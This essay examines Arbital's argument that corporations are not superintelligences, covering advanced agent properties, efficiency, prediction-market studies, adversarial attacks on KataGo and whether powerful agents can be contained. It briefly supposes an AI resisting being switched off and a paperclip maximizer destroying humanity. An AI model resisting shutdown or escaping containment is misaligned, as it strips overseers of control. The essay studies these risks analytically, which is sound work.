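# Why corporations are not superintelligences: the Arbital argument

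## The claim that corporations are superintelligences, and how the essay tests it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that outperforms every human at every kind of thinking. Much work on AI safety starts from the worry that people might build such a mind, fail to give it the goals they intended, and be unable to stop it. A common response, called the corporate analogy, is that corporations are already superintelligences, or at least close enough to show what one would be like. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* is a short reply to this analogy from the mid-2010s.

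The analogy between corporations and superintelligences rests on undisputed facts. A large company can design an airliner better than any single engineer could. It may pursue goals that none of its employees hold, and it can outlive all its founders and do serious harm while most of its staff are just doing their jobs.

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) used these facts to argue that corporations are agents. A standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. Kuipers argued that a corporation fits this definition because it has goals, makes plans and uses resources to carry them out. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its members. It reasons partly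 through fixed business processes and partly by checking one person's decision against the firm's priorities before anyone acts on it. Kuipers also argued that a large corporation is a different agent from even its most powerful member, because Apple could not have fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 if the two were the same agent.

Kuipers also called corporations "potentially immortal". They have no fixed lifespan, so they can profit from compound interest for far longer than a person can, and competition eliminates those that do not act to survive. He described a bad future in which corporations subjugate people without wiping them out, much as people keep chickens and dairy cows. He did not think this was inevitable, and he argued that the law allows companies to weigh interests other than profit.

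Yet Kuipers never called corporations superintelligent. He said they lack consciousness, conscience and imagination, by which he meant the ability to envision something that does not yet exist. Apple relied on Steve Jobs for imagination. If Kuipers's argument works, it shows that corporations are agents, as are the unions, churches and governments he put in the same "genus", but it does not settle whether any of them is a superintelligence.

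*The UFAI among us*, a post from the early 2010s on the discussion forum LessWrong, went further. "UFAI" means "unfriendly AI", an AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. The author asked readers to imagine an AI that uses people as components, giving each a piece of a task, and then suggested that most of them already belonged to one. The author conceded that corporations are poorly designed, because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly, and focused mainly on their values. Suppose an Apple employee called Joe wants more money for himself. If Joe controlled Apple, it would give its money to him, but Apple instead pursues more money for Apple. The author inferred that the company has acquired its own values, human in form but centred on itself, and that any sufficiently intelligent competitor would develop similar ones. Corporations would then be a good guide to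 the values of early AIs.

Commenters found a simpler explanation. Corporations pursue what people want because people build and run them, and "money for Apple" largely means money for Apple's shareholders, who are people. This is a serious problem for the inference, because every corporation anyone has observed had human parts, which makes corporations weak evidence about the values of a mind without human parts. The author also admitted choosing the term "UFAI" more for emotional impact than for accuracy.

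### Three conclusions from one premise

People who accept the analogy disagree sharply about what follows from it. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles sorts them into three camps and notes that they divide mostly along political lines.

Some conclude that corporations are the real danger and should be controlled much more tightly or abolished. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made roughly this argument about capitalism as a whole, in an article that Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) set out to rebut. A 2013 Quiet Babylon blog post expresses the underlying idea in its title, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*.

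Others find the comparison reassuring because corporations have helped make people vastly richer over the last two centuries, with side effects that this camp considers minor. They conclude that superintelligence should be no worse. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, for example, describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been "a great force for good in the world". The AI researcher Katja Grace argues more cautiously that the track record of corporations is a reason to doubt the basic case for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that she picked the wrong organisations. It argues that the governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any company, so they better show the worst that organisations can do.

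The remaining camp hopes to learn from how societies have kept corporations under enough control to benefit from them without being destroyed by them. Perhaps the same methods would work on AI. Miles addresses his video to this group.

These conclusions cannot all be right, since one requires corporations to be a grave threat and another requires them not to be. But they all depend on the premise that corporations resemble superintelligences in the ways that determine how dangerous a superintelligence would be, and the essay disputes that premise.

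### What counts as a superintelligence

Arbital was a reference site where Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, set out much of his thinking about AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The site's pages define terms and link to one another, and the essay on corporations relies on definitions from other pages.

Arbital's *Superintelligent* begins with a scale for performance within a single domain, meaning a class of problems:

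- *subhuman*: worse than most humans
- *par-human*: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others
- *weakly superhuman*: better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time
- *strongly superhuman*: better than every human by a significant margin
- *optimal*: impossible to improve on

A superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because of games like noughts and crosses, which a competent adult already plays perfectly. The mathematician I. J. Good earlier called much the same idea an "ultraintelligent machine", which could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

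The important word in Arbital's definition is "every". As Miles points out, a pocket calculator is strongly superhuman at arithmetic, yet people don't worry about calculators. A company that designs better rockets than any single engineer has likewise shown superhuman ability in only one domain.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, another LessWrong post, defends the analogy by challenging this requirement. It quotes the AI risk writer Luke Muehlhauser making the standard point that organisations do not beat people at everything, since they are not usually the best at composing novels or proving theorems. The post argues that only the skills relevant to an entity's goals should count, so an oil company's inability to write good novels is no evidence against its intelligence. This is too broad as a definition of general intelligence, because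 it would include a chess program, which has every skill it needs to win at chess. The argument is harder to dismiss as a point about danger, because an organisation could do enormous harm without being able to write well.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* divides the concept differently, into three kinds. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Quality superintelligence thinks better thoughts. Collective superintelligence arises when many smaller minds together far outperform any one of them. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, applies the three kinds to corporations and finds them closest to the collective kind, because they do very well at any job that splits into many human-sized pieces, such as designing all the parts of a smartphone. But no number of employees will write an operating system in one minute, and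 ten thousand average physicists would probably not have arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did.

Even the label "collective superintelligence" does not quite fit corporations. Bostrom reserves it for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing human group, which rules out today's corporations by definition. They have a more ordinary collective intelligence. One reader of the AISafety.info article objected that a clever enough organisation might let many human-level minds imitate a single greater one, and so achieve depth or even speed. Perhaps it could, but nobody has yet built such an organisation.

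### Going down the list

Corporations are therefore not superintelligences by either Arbital's definition or Bostrom's. But they could still be a good model of superintelligence without meeting either definition. Arbital holds that most alignment problems should appear before an AI reaches full superintelligence. If so, superintelligence is the wrong test for whether something poses those problems.

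Asking whether corporations are "smart" doesn't help either, because they are smarter than individuals in some ways and duller in others. Placing them on a sliding scale also invites the continuum fallacy, the mistake of treating two things as alike because no sharp line separates them. The essay instead lists specific thresholds and examines which of them corporations fully meet.

The list comes from Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*. An advanced agent property is an ability that raises a new safety problem once an AI has it. For example, a chess program will never resist being switched off, because it doesn't know that it runs on a computer. An AI could resist if it knew that it had an off-switch, understood that it would achieve less of its goal if someone pressed it, and could plan across many fields to prevent that. The list therefore includes both awareness of the big picture and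 the ability to plan across fields. Arbital sets aside whether such a machine is "truly" intelligent, because the label hardly matters if a program is building a sphere around the sun.

The essay's verdicts on corporations are as follows.

| Property | Do corporations have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence, and planning across many fields | Yes | Their members have it |
| Strategic awareness of the wider world | Yes | Their members have it |
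| Modelling people well enough to try to deceive them | Yes | Their members can do it |
| Superhuman performance | Only on parallel tasks, which many people can work on at once | Boeing designs better airliners than any one of its engineers could, but a company would play Go little better than its best player |
| Vingean unpredictability and cognitive uncontainability (others cannot predict its exact actions or hold all its possible strategies in mind) | Not in general | Humans do its thinking |
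| Strong cognitive uncontainability (it wins by means others would not recognise as a solution) | Not without secret knowledge | Its researchers would have to know facts about the field that outsiders do not |
| Epistemic efficiency (nobody can predict which way its estimates will err) | No, with rare and narrow exceptions | Very few firms run well-funded internal prediction markets, where staff bet on outcomes |
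| Instrumental efficiency (nobody can think of a better strategy for its goals) | No | No known method pools people's strategic judgement well enough |
| Improving its own thinking | Very little | A firm cannot redesign the human brains it depends on |
| Faster thought | No | Hiring more people does not speed up any one of them |

When corporations clearly pass a test, it is mostly because people can do the same thing. Arbital separates abilities that matter regardless of how humans perform, such as strategic awareness, from abilities it measures against human performance, such as the two kinds of efficiency. Corporations have most of the abilities in the first group, with self-improvement as the main exception. They mostly fall short in the second group, also because their members are human. Having many members lets them far outperform any individual only on tasks that can be done in parallel.

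Counting passes and failures in the table would mean little, because Arbital does not strictly define "advanced" and marks part of its list as unfinished. The list also includes what Arbital calls pivotal material capabilities, such as a strong mastery of biology or quickly self-replicating infrastructure, but the essay does not separately assess whether corporations have them. A large pharmaceutical company surely comes closer to having them than any individual does.

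The essay contrasts corporations with the paperclip maximizer, a standard imaginary AI whose only goal, deliberately absurd, is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could kill people without hating them, because it could turn their atoms into paperclips. The example helps separate having a goal at odds with human welfare from being able to achieve that goal against all resistance, two ideas that the corporate analogy tends to blend. Arbital supposes that a paperclip maximizer could rewrite its own algorithms, think far faster than people do, and run as one enormous brain or as many perfectly cooperative copies. To get more thinking done, a corporation has to hire more people and have them talk to one another.

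Arbital's thesis is that corporations have "relatively few of the advanced-agent properties" that would let one mistake in aligning them "immediately kill all humans and turn the future light cone into paperclips". (The future light cone is the whole region of space and time that anything starting from here could ever affect.) The thesis is narrow because it concerns only a single error that kills everyone before anybody can correct it. It allows that corporations are intelligent, and Arbital credits them with general intelligence in the first rows of its table. It also allows that they do serious harm, such as poisoning a river or corrupting a legislature. Even the slow subjugation that Kuipers feared, with corporations gathering wealth and political power over generations, is compatible with every verdict in the table.

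## Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

Two rows of that table, on epistemic and instrumental efficiency, give a separate and much shorter argument that corporations are not superintelligences. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines both terms by what an observer can know about an agent's mistakes.

Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. Suppose an agent estimates a quantity at P, and the true value is Y. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if, given everything you know, your expected value for its error is zero:

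E(Y − P | everything you know) = 0

Instrumental efficiency concerns choices. Let U be the agent's utility function, which measures how well an outcome serves the agent's own goals, and let s* be the strategy it chooses. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if, for every alternative strategy s that you can devise,

E(U | s*) ≥ E(U | s)

Both definitions are relative to an observer and to a domain. A chess engine may be efficient relative to a casual player but not to a grandmaster, and its skill at chess is no evidence of how well it would estimate house prices. Arbital calls an agent "efficient" without qualification only if it is efficient in both senses, in every domain, relative to all of humanity.

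An agent with either kind of efficiency can still make errors of any size, but you can't foresee their direction. In Arbital's example, a superintelligence estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Its estimate could be badly wrong, but you should not be able to predict that it will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate.

The nearest familiar parallel to epistemic efficiency is the short-run price of a large company's shares. These prices sometimes fall sharply, so they can be wrong. But Arbital argues that anyone who claims to have a reliable way to predict 10% moves a month ahead is mistaken. A person who makes steady money from a simple trading strategy has more likely taken on a risk of rare but ruinous losses than found predictable errors in the prices.

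An example of instrumental efficiency is a strong chess engine playing an ordinary player. If the engine makes a move that looks bad, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks, or that the move they expected is worse. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares such an agent to a time machine that outputs whichever action leads to the most of what the agent wants. The metaphor describes how the agent chooses among its options, not how powerful it is.

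The same reasoning applies to the paperclip maximizer. Suppose someone predicts that it would do X, and you can think of a strategy Y that would yield more paperclips. You can infer that it won't do X, unless Y has a hidden flaw or X has a hidden advantage, but you can't infer that it will do Y, since it may have found something even better. Arbital uses this mainly to reject predictions that a very capable AI would overlook something a person could notice in five minutes.

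### The short argument

The Arbital argument is that a superintelligence is efficient relative to people in every domain and corporations are not, so corporations are not superintelligences.

The first premise nearly follows from the definition of a superintelligence as at least as good as any human in every cognitive domain. A commenter on Arbital's page tried to prove it by contradiction. Suppose people could predict an error in a superintelligence's estimate. Predicting errors is a cognitive task, so the superintelligence would be at least as good at it and would know about the error too. If it corrects every error it knows about, the error can't be there. The proof depends on the superintelligence making these corrections, which is plausible for estimates because revising a number takes almost no effort.

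Arbital supports the second premise by arguing that nobody can confidently dismiss a claim that a company could do 10% better by acting differently, on any reasonable account of what it is trying to maximise, such as its future cash flows. Business history is full of companies making obvious mistakes, and readers accept these stories, whereas an economist would doubt a story about a large, lasting and predictable error in short-run share prices. Arbital adds that if companies were instrumentally efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear plant design any human could imagine just by writing a contract that rewarded it, which standard economic theory does not predict.

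A company's share price can be epistemically efficient even when the company is not instrumentally efficient. Suppose investors agree that a company is worth $80 a share under its present chief executive and would be worth $100 under a competent one, but they are sure the board will not make the change. The right price is then $80. Nobody can predict that the price will rise, so it is epistemically efficient. But every investor can see that replacing the chief executive would add $20 a share, so the company is not instrumentally efficient.

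This also explains how a mistake can persist after everyone has noticed it. If a share is too cheap, investors can profit by buying it, and their buying raises the price until the error is gone. But if a chief executive is bad, buying a few shares only gives the investor part of a badly run company. Someone could buy enough shares to control the board, but a takeover is expensive. The mistake can last as long as correcting it would cost more than whoever corrects it would gain.

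Arbital's main evidence is that share prices commonly rise immediately after a company fires its chief executive, or gives up some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years, but it gives no figures. Such a rise shows that investors value the company more highly than before the announcement, and it may understate the cost of the mistake. In the example above, if investors had thought there was an even chance of a dismissal, the shares would have traded at $90 and risen by only $10.

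But a rise in the share price does not show whether the board had been wrong, or for how long. The board may have acted as soon as the evidence turned against the chief executive. The announcement may also have included other good news, such as an admired successor, and investors may be mistaken about what the successor will achieve. A list of price rises would leave out the dismissals after which prices fell. Better evidence would be a record, made beforehand, of what investors thought the company would be worth with and without its chief executive. Markets in conditional share prices could provide this, but as Arbital notes, most companies have never tried them.

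### Measuring corporate mistakes

Some companies have run simpler prediction markets, in which each bet is a security that employees can trade. If a security pays $1 when a product launches on time and trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of an on-time launch at about 70%. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied such markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials. (The version that Cowgill and Zitzewitz published in 2015 leaves the third company anonymous.)

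| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Employees with relevant expertise | 58 hand-picked employees |
| Main subjects | Whether the company would meet its quarterly goals | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | Economic data, commodity prices and politics |
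| Number of markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Mean squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% and 9% lower, in two kinds of market |

The markets beat the experts at all three companies. At Ford, they beat the official sales forecast, which the company uses to plan production, but the comparison rests on only 78 observations, and a difference that large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. Google and Koch had no formal forecast for comparison, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred the experts' expectations from the ranges or thresholds they had set when designing the securities. Those experts may have put in less effort than Ford's forecasters.

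A market can beat an expert and still be inefficient. Cowgill and Zitzewitz tested for efficiency directly, by checking whether the expected difference between a security's payoff and its price was zero, given what people knew at the time of each trade. Koch's markets passed almost completely, but Google's did not, because they were too optimistic. Other things equal, a security tied to the best outcome for Google was overpriced by about 10 percentage points, or about 24 points in markets on whether projects would finish on time. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. More experienced traders bet against the biases the study identified, and those biases had disappeared by the end of the period.

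Ford's sales markets had a different weakness. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz combined the market's forecast with the official one, the official forecast still received substantial weight (0.38, against 0.67 for the market). Most traders had no access to the official forecast. Someone who saw both forecasts could have improved on either, so neither was efficient relative to that person.

These results support Arbital's claim that corporations are not epistemically efficient, but suggest that exceptions may be easier to create than the essay implies. The essay allows for efficiency only where a company has an internal market with high participation and a generous subsidy. Koch's markets had 57 active traders and no cash prizes. The company did publicise its best traders, and they averaged 220 trades each.

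An accurate forecast helps a company only if it influences what the company does. A senior Google executive told staff that the company had failed for six quarters in a row to fill an important post, and that employees betting in the internal market had predicted this. The company changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers had shut down or restricted markets after traders predicted trouble with a project. One of these projects became a well-known debacle.

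These four may not all be corporate mistakes. A market that reveals a failing project may create inside information, which restricts employees' share trading or forces early disclosure. Employees may also work harder when they are optimistic. But if managers reject a market because they dislike a clear measure of how badly their project is going, the company loses useful information to protect them. Companies have not entirely abandoned internal prediction markets. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) notes that Google later started a new one.

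Economists have measured, in dollars, how far retail chains' pricing falls short of instrumental efficiency. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though the stores' customers and local competition vary widely. They estimated how strongly sales in different stores respond to price, and calculated that the median chain earns about $16 million a year less than it would with the best prices.

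If a chain's goal is profit and the estimates are right, DellaVigna and Gentzkow have described a better strategy than the one it follows, so the chain is not instrumentally efficient. They discuss managerial inertia as one explanation, but others reflect less badly on the chains. Different prices in different towns may annoy customers, and committing to a single price may soften competition between chains. Retail managers also often say that store-by-store pricing is hard to do. A calculation that omits these factors will overstate the lost profit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also found that differences in average prices between chains were broadly in line with optimal pricing, so the chains seem to get the overall level about right but miss the variation between stores.

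### Superhuman but not efficient

A company can still be superhuman at something, because an agent can outperform every human in a domain while making mistakes that humans can recognise. Arbital accepted this about the chess programs of its day, which were far stronger than any human player but could still make moves that looked like mistakes and were.

The Go program KataGo is a more striking case. It learned by playing against itself, and at normal settings it is much stronger than the best human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to anticipate its replies. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman setting. It still won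 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to defend. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often falls sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

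KataGo is neither epistemically nor instrumentally efficient relative to a player who knows this trick. The player can see that the 99% estimate is too high, and can point to a move that would save the ring. But people had used KataGo since 2019 as an opponent and to analyse games, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Until then, even a strong player would have had good reason to treat KataGo as efficient. Failing to find an agent's mistakes is therefore fairly weak evidence that nobody could find them.

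The weakness has been hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added examples of the attack to its training. The resulting program resisted the original adversary, but a new one using a larger ring beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move. The researchers then put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training against successive attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at the same search setting. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and a retrained adversary won 78% of games against it.

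The defences increased the compute needed for an attack, and training against any one fixed attack took little compute. But the programs did not learn the general lesson, which Tseng and colleagues say humans can easily explain to a novice. Superhuman performance therefore does not imply efficiency, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

### Sufficient but not necessary

If an AI can be superhuman without being efficient, it might also be dangerous without being efficient. This is a problem for the short argument, because showing that corporations are inefficient would then not settle whether they resemble dangerous AIs.

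A commenter on Arbital's efficiency page is willing to agree that corporations are not superintelligences in Arbital's sense, but objects that this has little bearing on how people use the analogy. The commenter argues that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency, and that the safety problem does not change in kind when an AI becomes "smarter in every way" than people. Efficiency is sufficient for many of the effects that matter but necessary for almost none of them. In the commenter's view, assuming efficiency even makes safety easier, presumably because designers could then rely on the AI not to blunder. The commenter also thinks people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation rather than an idealised human, though neither picture is very good.

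Arbital's own pages concede much of this. The list of advanced agent properties calls efficiency sufficient, "though not necessary", for an AI to use any tactic a human can think of. A comment below the list adds that its author often describes safety problems as hard precisely because an AI is not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.

According to the reply printed below the objection, efficiency is a useful concept because it is a plausible result of enough cognitive power and has understandable precedents in market prices and game-playing programs. It also answers people who predict that a powerful AI will miss an obvious strategy, and it is one of several compact properties that separate superintelligences from "much weaker objects like corporations". The reply grants that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but maintains that an AI that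 is efficient in no domain is not relevant, since it could not even play superhuman chess.

That last claim is wrong if efficiency is relative to everyone. KataGo plays superhuman Go but is not efficient at it, and the Arbital page containing the reply says much the same about chess programs. The claim is more defensible if it means efficiency relative to an ordinary player, but then it doesn't distinguish AIs from corporations as clearly, since Boeing's engineers are presumably efficient at designing wings relative to someone who has never studied aerodynamics.

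The objection therefore succeeds against the short argument when that argument is used as a reply to the analogy, because people can stop calling corporations "superintelligences" and keep the comparison. Humans are not efficient relative to one another either, and some have still done enormous harm.

Efficiency remains useful for the narrower question of how easily people can find and exploit an agent's mistakes. Employees, investors and rivals can often see a corporation's mistakes, even when none of them can profit from correcting them. Finding KataGo's mistakes took a training run equivalent to about 2,200 days on a single high-end processor, and the researchers could practise against an unchanging copy as often as they liked. People facing a dangerous AI might have no such copy, and could lose before they found the flaw.

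## What a group of people can do, and whether it can be predicted

A corporation can outthink its members only by combining their work, and some kinds of work combine much better than others. Designing an airliner can mostly be done in parallel, with one team working on the wings while others work on the wiring and the cabin. That is why Arbital uses Boeing as its example of a company that far outperforms any one of its engineers.

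Choosing a move in the board game Go does not split up this way. Arbital's example is a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It could do little more than find its strongest player and let that person choose the moves, so it would lose to the world champion. The date matters because in 2016 DeepMind, a Google company, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It did so by building a program, AlphaGo, rather than by pooling its staff's judgement.

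According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, and companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee. If so, hiring another ten thousand people does little to improve a company's strategy, the ability that would matter most in a conflict.

### Two games against the world

Arbital's example of a group failing to beat an individual is a 1999 chess game. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played White against "the World", a team open to anyone who wanted to vote over the internet. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The game ran at about one move a day, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Four strong teenage players published recommendations, and Microsoft, which hosted the game, ran a discussion forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

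In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Michael Nielsen reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same game. He argues that coordination let the World play far better than its members could have alone. Voters in an earlier game, without the same support, had lost easily to another champion, Anatoly Karpov. Against Kasparov, one of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected ideas from the forum and from stronger players, and kept a public tree of possible moves with the best arguments for and against each. The World followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, and he was reading the World's forum as he played.

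Later computer analysis showed that the position after move 50 was a draw with best play. Voters made the losing mistake on move 54, when they followed Krush instead of choosing a move by another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, that would have kept the draw.

A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay was less impressed. With a day for each move, anyone can consult books and try out moves on a real board, so Kasparov's exceptional ability to calculate in his head matters less. The commenter guessed that two weaker grandmasters analysing together would be about his equal at that pace. On this view, the World was a small group of experts with thousands of followers. If so, the game is poor evidence for the wisdom of crowds, but it still counts against the claim that a group plays about as well as its best member, because the experts played better together than any of them would have alone.

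A larger game in 2025 had a different result. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played White against the users of Chess.com, and each side had 24 hours per move. Rediff (2025) noted that people had predicted an easy win for him, but the World forced a draw by repeating the position. According to TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, the game lasted 32 moves and six weeks, and the World cast 508,000 votes with advice from five coaches. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* also reports a draw, but counts 33 moves.

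The World nearly lost much earlier, on move five, when a move that would have given away a piece got 35% of the vote and fell only 700 votes short of being played. Carlsen said afterwards that the World had played "very, very sound chess" and that it never gave him a chance after the opening.

One draw does not show that the World was as strong as Carlsen, since strong players often draw with stronger ones. Free chess programs were also far better than any human by 2025, so even a few voters who consulted one could have improved the team's play. But a team that relied on one would be unlikely to have come so close to losing a piece on move five. The two games do suggest that Arbital sets the limit a little low. A well-coordinated group can play better than its members, perhaps about as well as the best human in the world. Neither game gives any sign of a group playing far beyond that.

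### Keeping the best idea

Robert Miles, in the video that sorts the analogy's supporters into camps, offers a simple model of why groups improve so slowly at tasks that don't split up. Everyone on a team proposes an idea, and the team keeps the best one. The quality of each person's idea follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The expected quality of the best of n ideas is then

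100 + 20 × e(n)

where e(n) is the average size of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

| People | Expected best idea | Figure Miles gives in the video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 107 |
| 100 | 150 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 135 |
| 7 billion | 228 | none |

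Miles's figures are too low for the distribution he describes and would fit a standard deviation of about 11. His conclusion still holds, because each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller improvement than the one before. One person would match the typical idea of a thousand-person team only about once in 1,700 attempts, so the team is clearly superhuman. But a single mind whose ordinary ideas scored 230 would do as well as all of humanity working together.

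The model overestimates real companies, as Miles points out. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, but colleagues with the same training tend to think of the same things. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is 0.5, the expected best of a thousand ideas falls from 165 to about 146.

The model also assumes that the team can recognise its best idea. If the managers' ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the idea they choose from a thousand will have an expected quality of about 132. The World had this problem on move 54, when it was shown Bacrot's drawing move and voted for another. Miles's example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which did much to win the game, though a commentator at first took it for a mistake. If someone on a corporate Go team had suggested it, the team would probably have turned it down. Judging an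 idea is often easier than having it, but not always by much. Anyone can see that a rocket design is bad after the rocket explodes, but seeing it in the blueprints takes nearly the same skills as designing a good rocket.

The points in this model have no fixed value, which limits what it can show about danger. In a winner-take-all contest such as a patent race, an idea that scores only slightly higher than a rival's may be worth far more.

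### Throughput and reaction speed

Adding people also improves how much work a company completes more than how quickly it can respond. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to complete one piece of work. Sending a disk by post has high throughput and high latency, because the disk carries a huge amount of data but none of it arrives for days.

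Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers almost ten times as fast as one person, because each can take a hundred of them. They can't divide up a simulation of a thousand seconds in the same way, because whoever simulates the hundredth second needs to know how the ninety-ninth ended. Most real work includes both kinds of task, and the serial part, which has to be done in sequence, limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If that part is a tenth of the job, no number of extra workers can make the whole job more than ten times faster.

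Coordination adds further delay. A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* estimated that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits of information a second, while the optic nerve carries about 10 million. These figures are rough, but they help explain why a thousand people do not work like one brain a thousand times the size. A company's decisions usually pass through several people, so the company often reacts more slowly than any of them would alone. Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can sometimes keep up with corporations.

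### Predicting an agent that is smarter than you

Even a slow agent would be hard to guard against if nobody could predict what it might do. The writer Vernor Vinge faced this problem of prediction when he proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, as an example. If you could predict every move it would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore can't predict all its moves, which is called Vingean unpredictability. This applies to an agent's exact actions but not to their results, since Deep Blue's programmers could be confident that it would try to win and would usually succeed.

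Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and someone builds a player called RandomBlue that picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

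The broader idea of cognitive uncontainability applies to any agent whose possible strategies you can't all hold in your own mind, whether or not anyone could lock it up. Superior intelligence is the usual cause, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a less capable program could also surprise people by searching among options that humans find hard to think about. Very simple domains are an exception, since even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't surprise an adult who knows the game.

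Strong cognitive uncontainability goes further, because you would not recognise the agent's solution even if you saw it in advance. People in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know the physics that makes it work.

### Are corporations containable?

Arbital argues that corporations are mostly containable because they consist of humans. It makes an exception for a company whose researchers know something about their field that outsiders do not. For example, a chemical company that had privately discovered a new kind of reaction might design a plant that rival engineers would dismiss as unworkable.

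This argument is in tension with Arbital's other claims. In its list of advanced agent properties, Arbital says that superhuman performance in a rich domain "strongly implies cognitive uncontainability". A domain is rich if further thought keeps turning up better solutions, which is surely true of airliner design. Arbital also calls corporations strongly superhuman at parallel tasks such as airliner design, so Boeing should be uncontainable when it designs airliners. The Deep Blue argument supports the same conclusion, since an engineer who could predict every detail of Boeing's next airliner could have designed it alone.

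Arbital's wording allows for exceptions like this in particular domains, because it denies only that corporations are unpredictable "in general". That removes the contradiction but weakens the argument. People do the thinking at Boeing too, so having people do the thinking can't be enough to make a company predictable.

A better reason is that a company's plans usually come in pieces that individual people understand. No single outsider could have predicted the whole airliner, but a rival manufacturer or a safety regulator can hire engineers who can check each part. So Boeing is uncontainable for one person but largely containable for another organisation with enough expertise. This also explains why secret knowledge matters, because outside experts who lack a crucial fact can't see why a part works, however many there are.

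### Can a company improve its own thinking?

Arbital says that corporations show little interest in improving how they think, and notes as part of its evidence that few have internal prediction markets. It adds that they couldn't improve much anyway, because they run almost entirely on human brains, which they can't redesign. When they try, they tend to produce bureaucracy instead of better executives.

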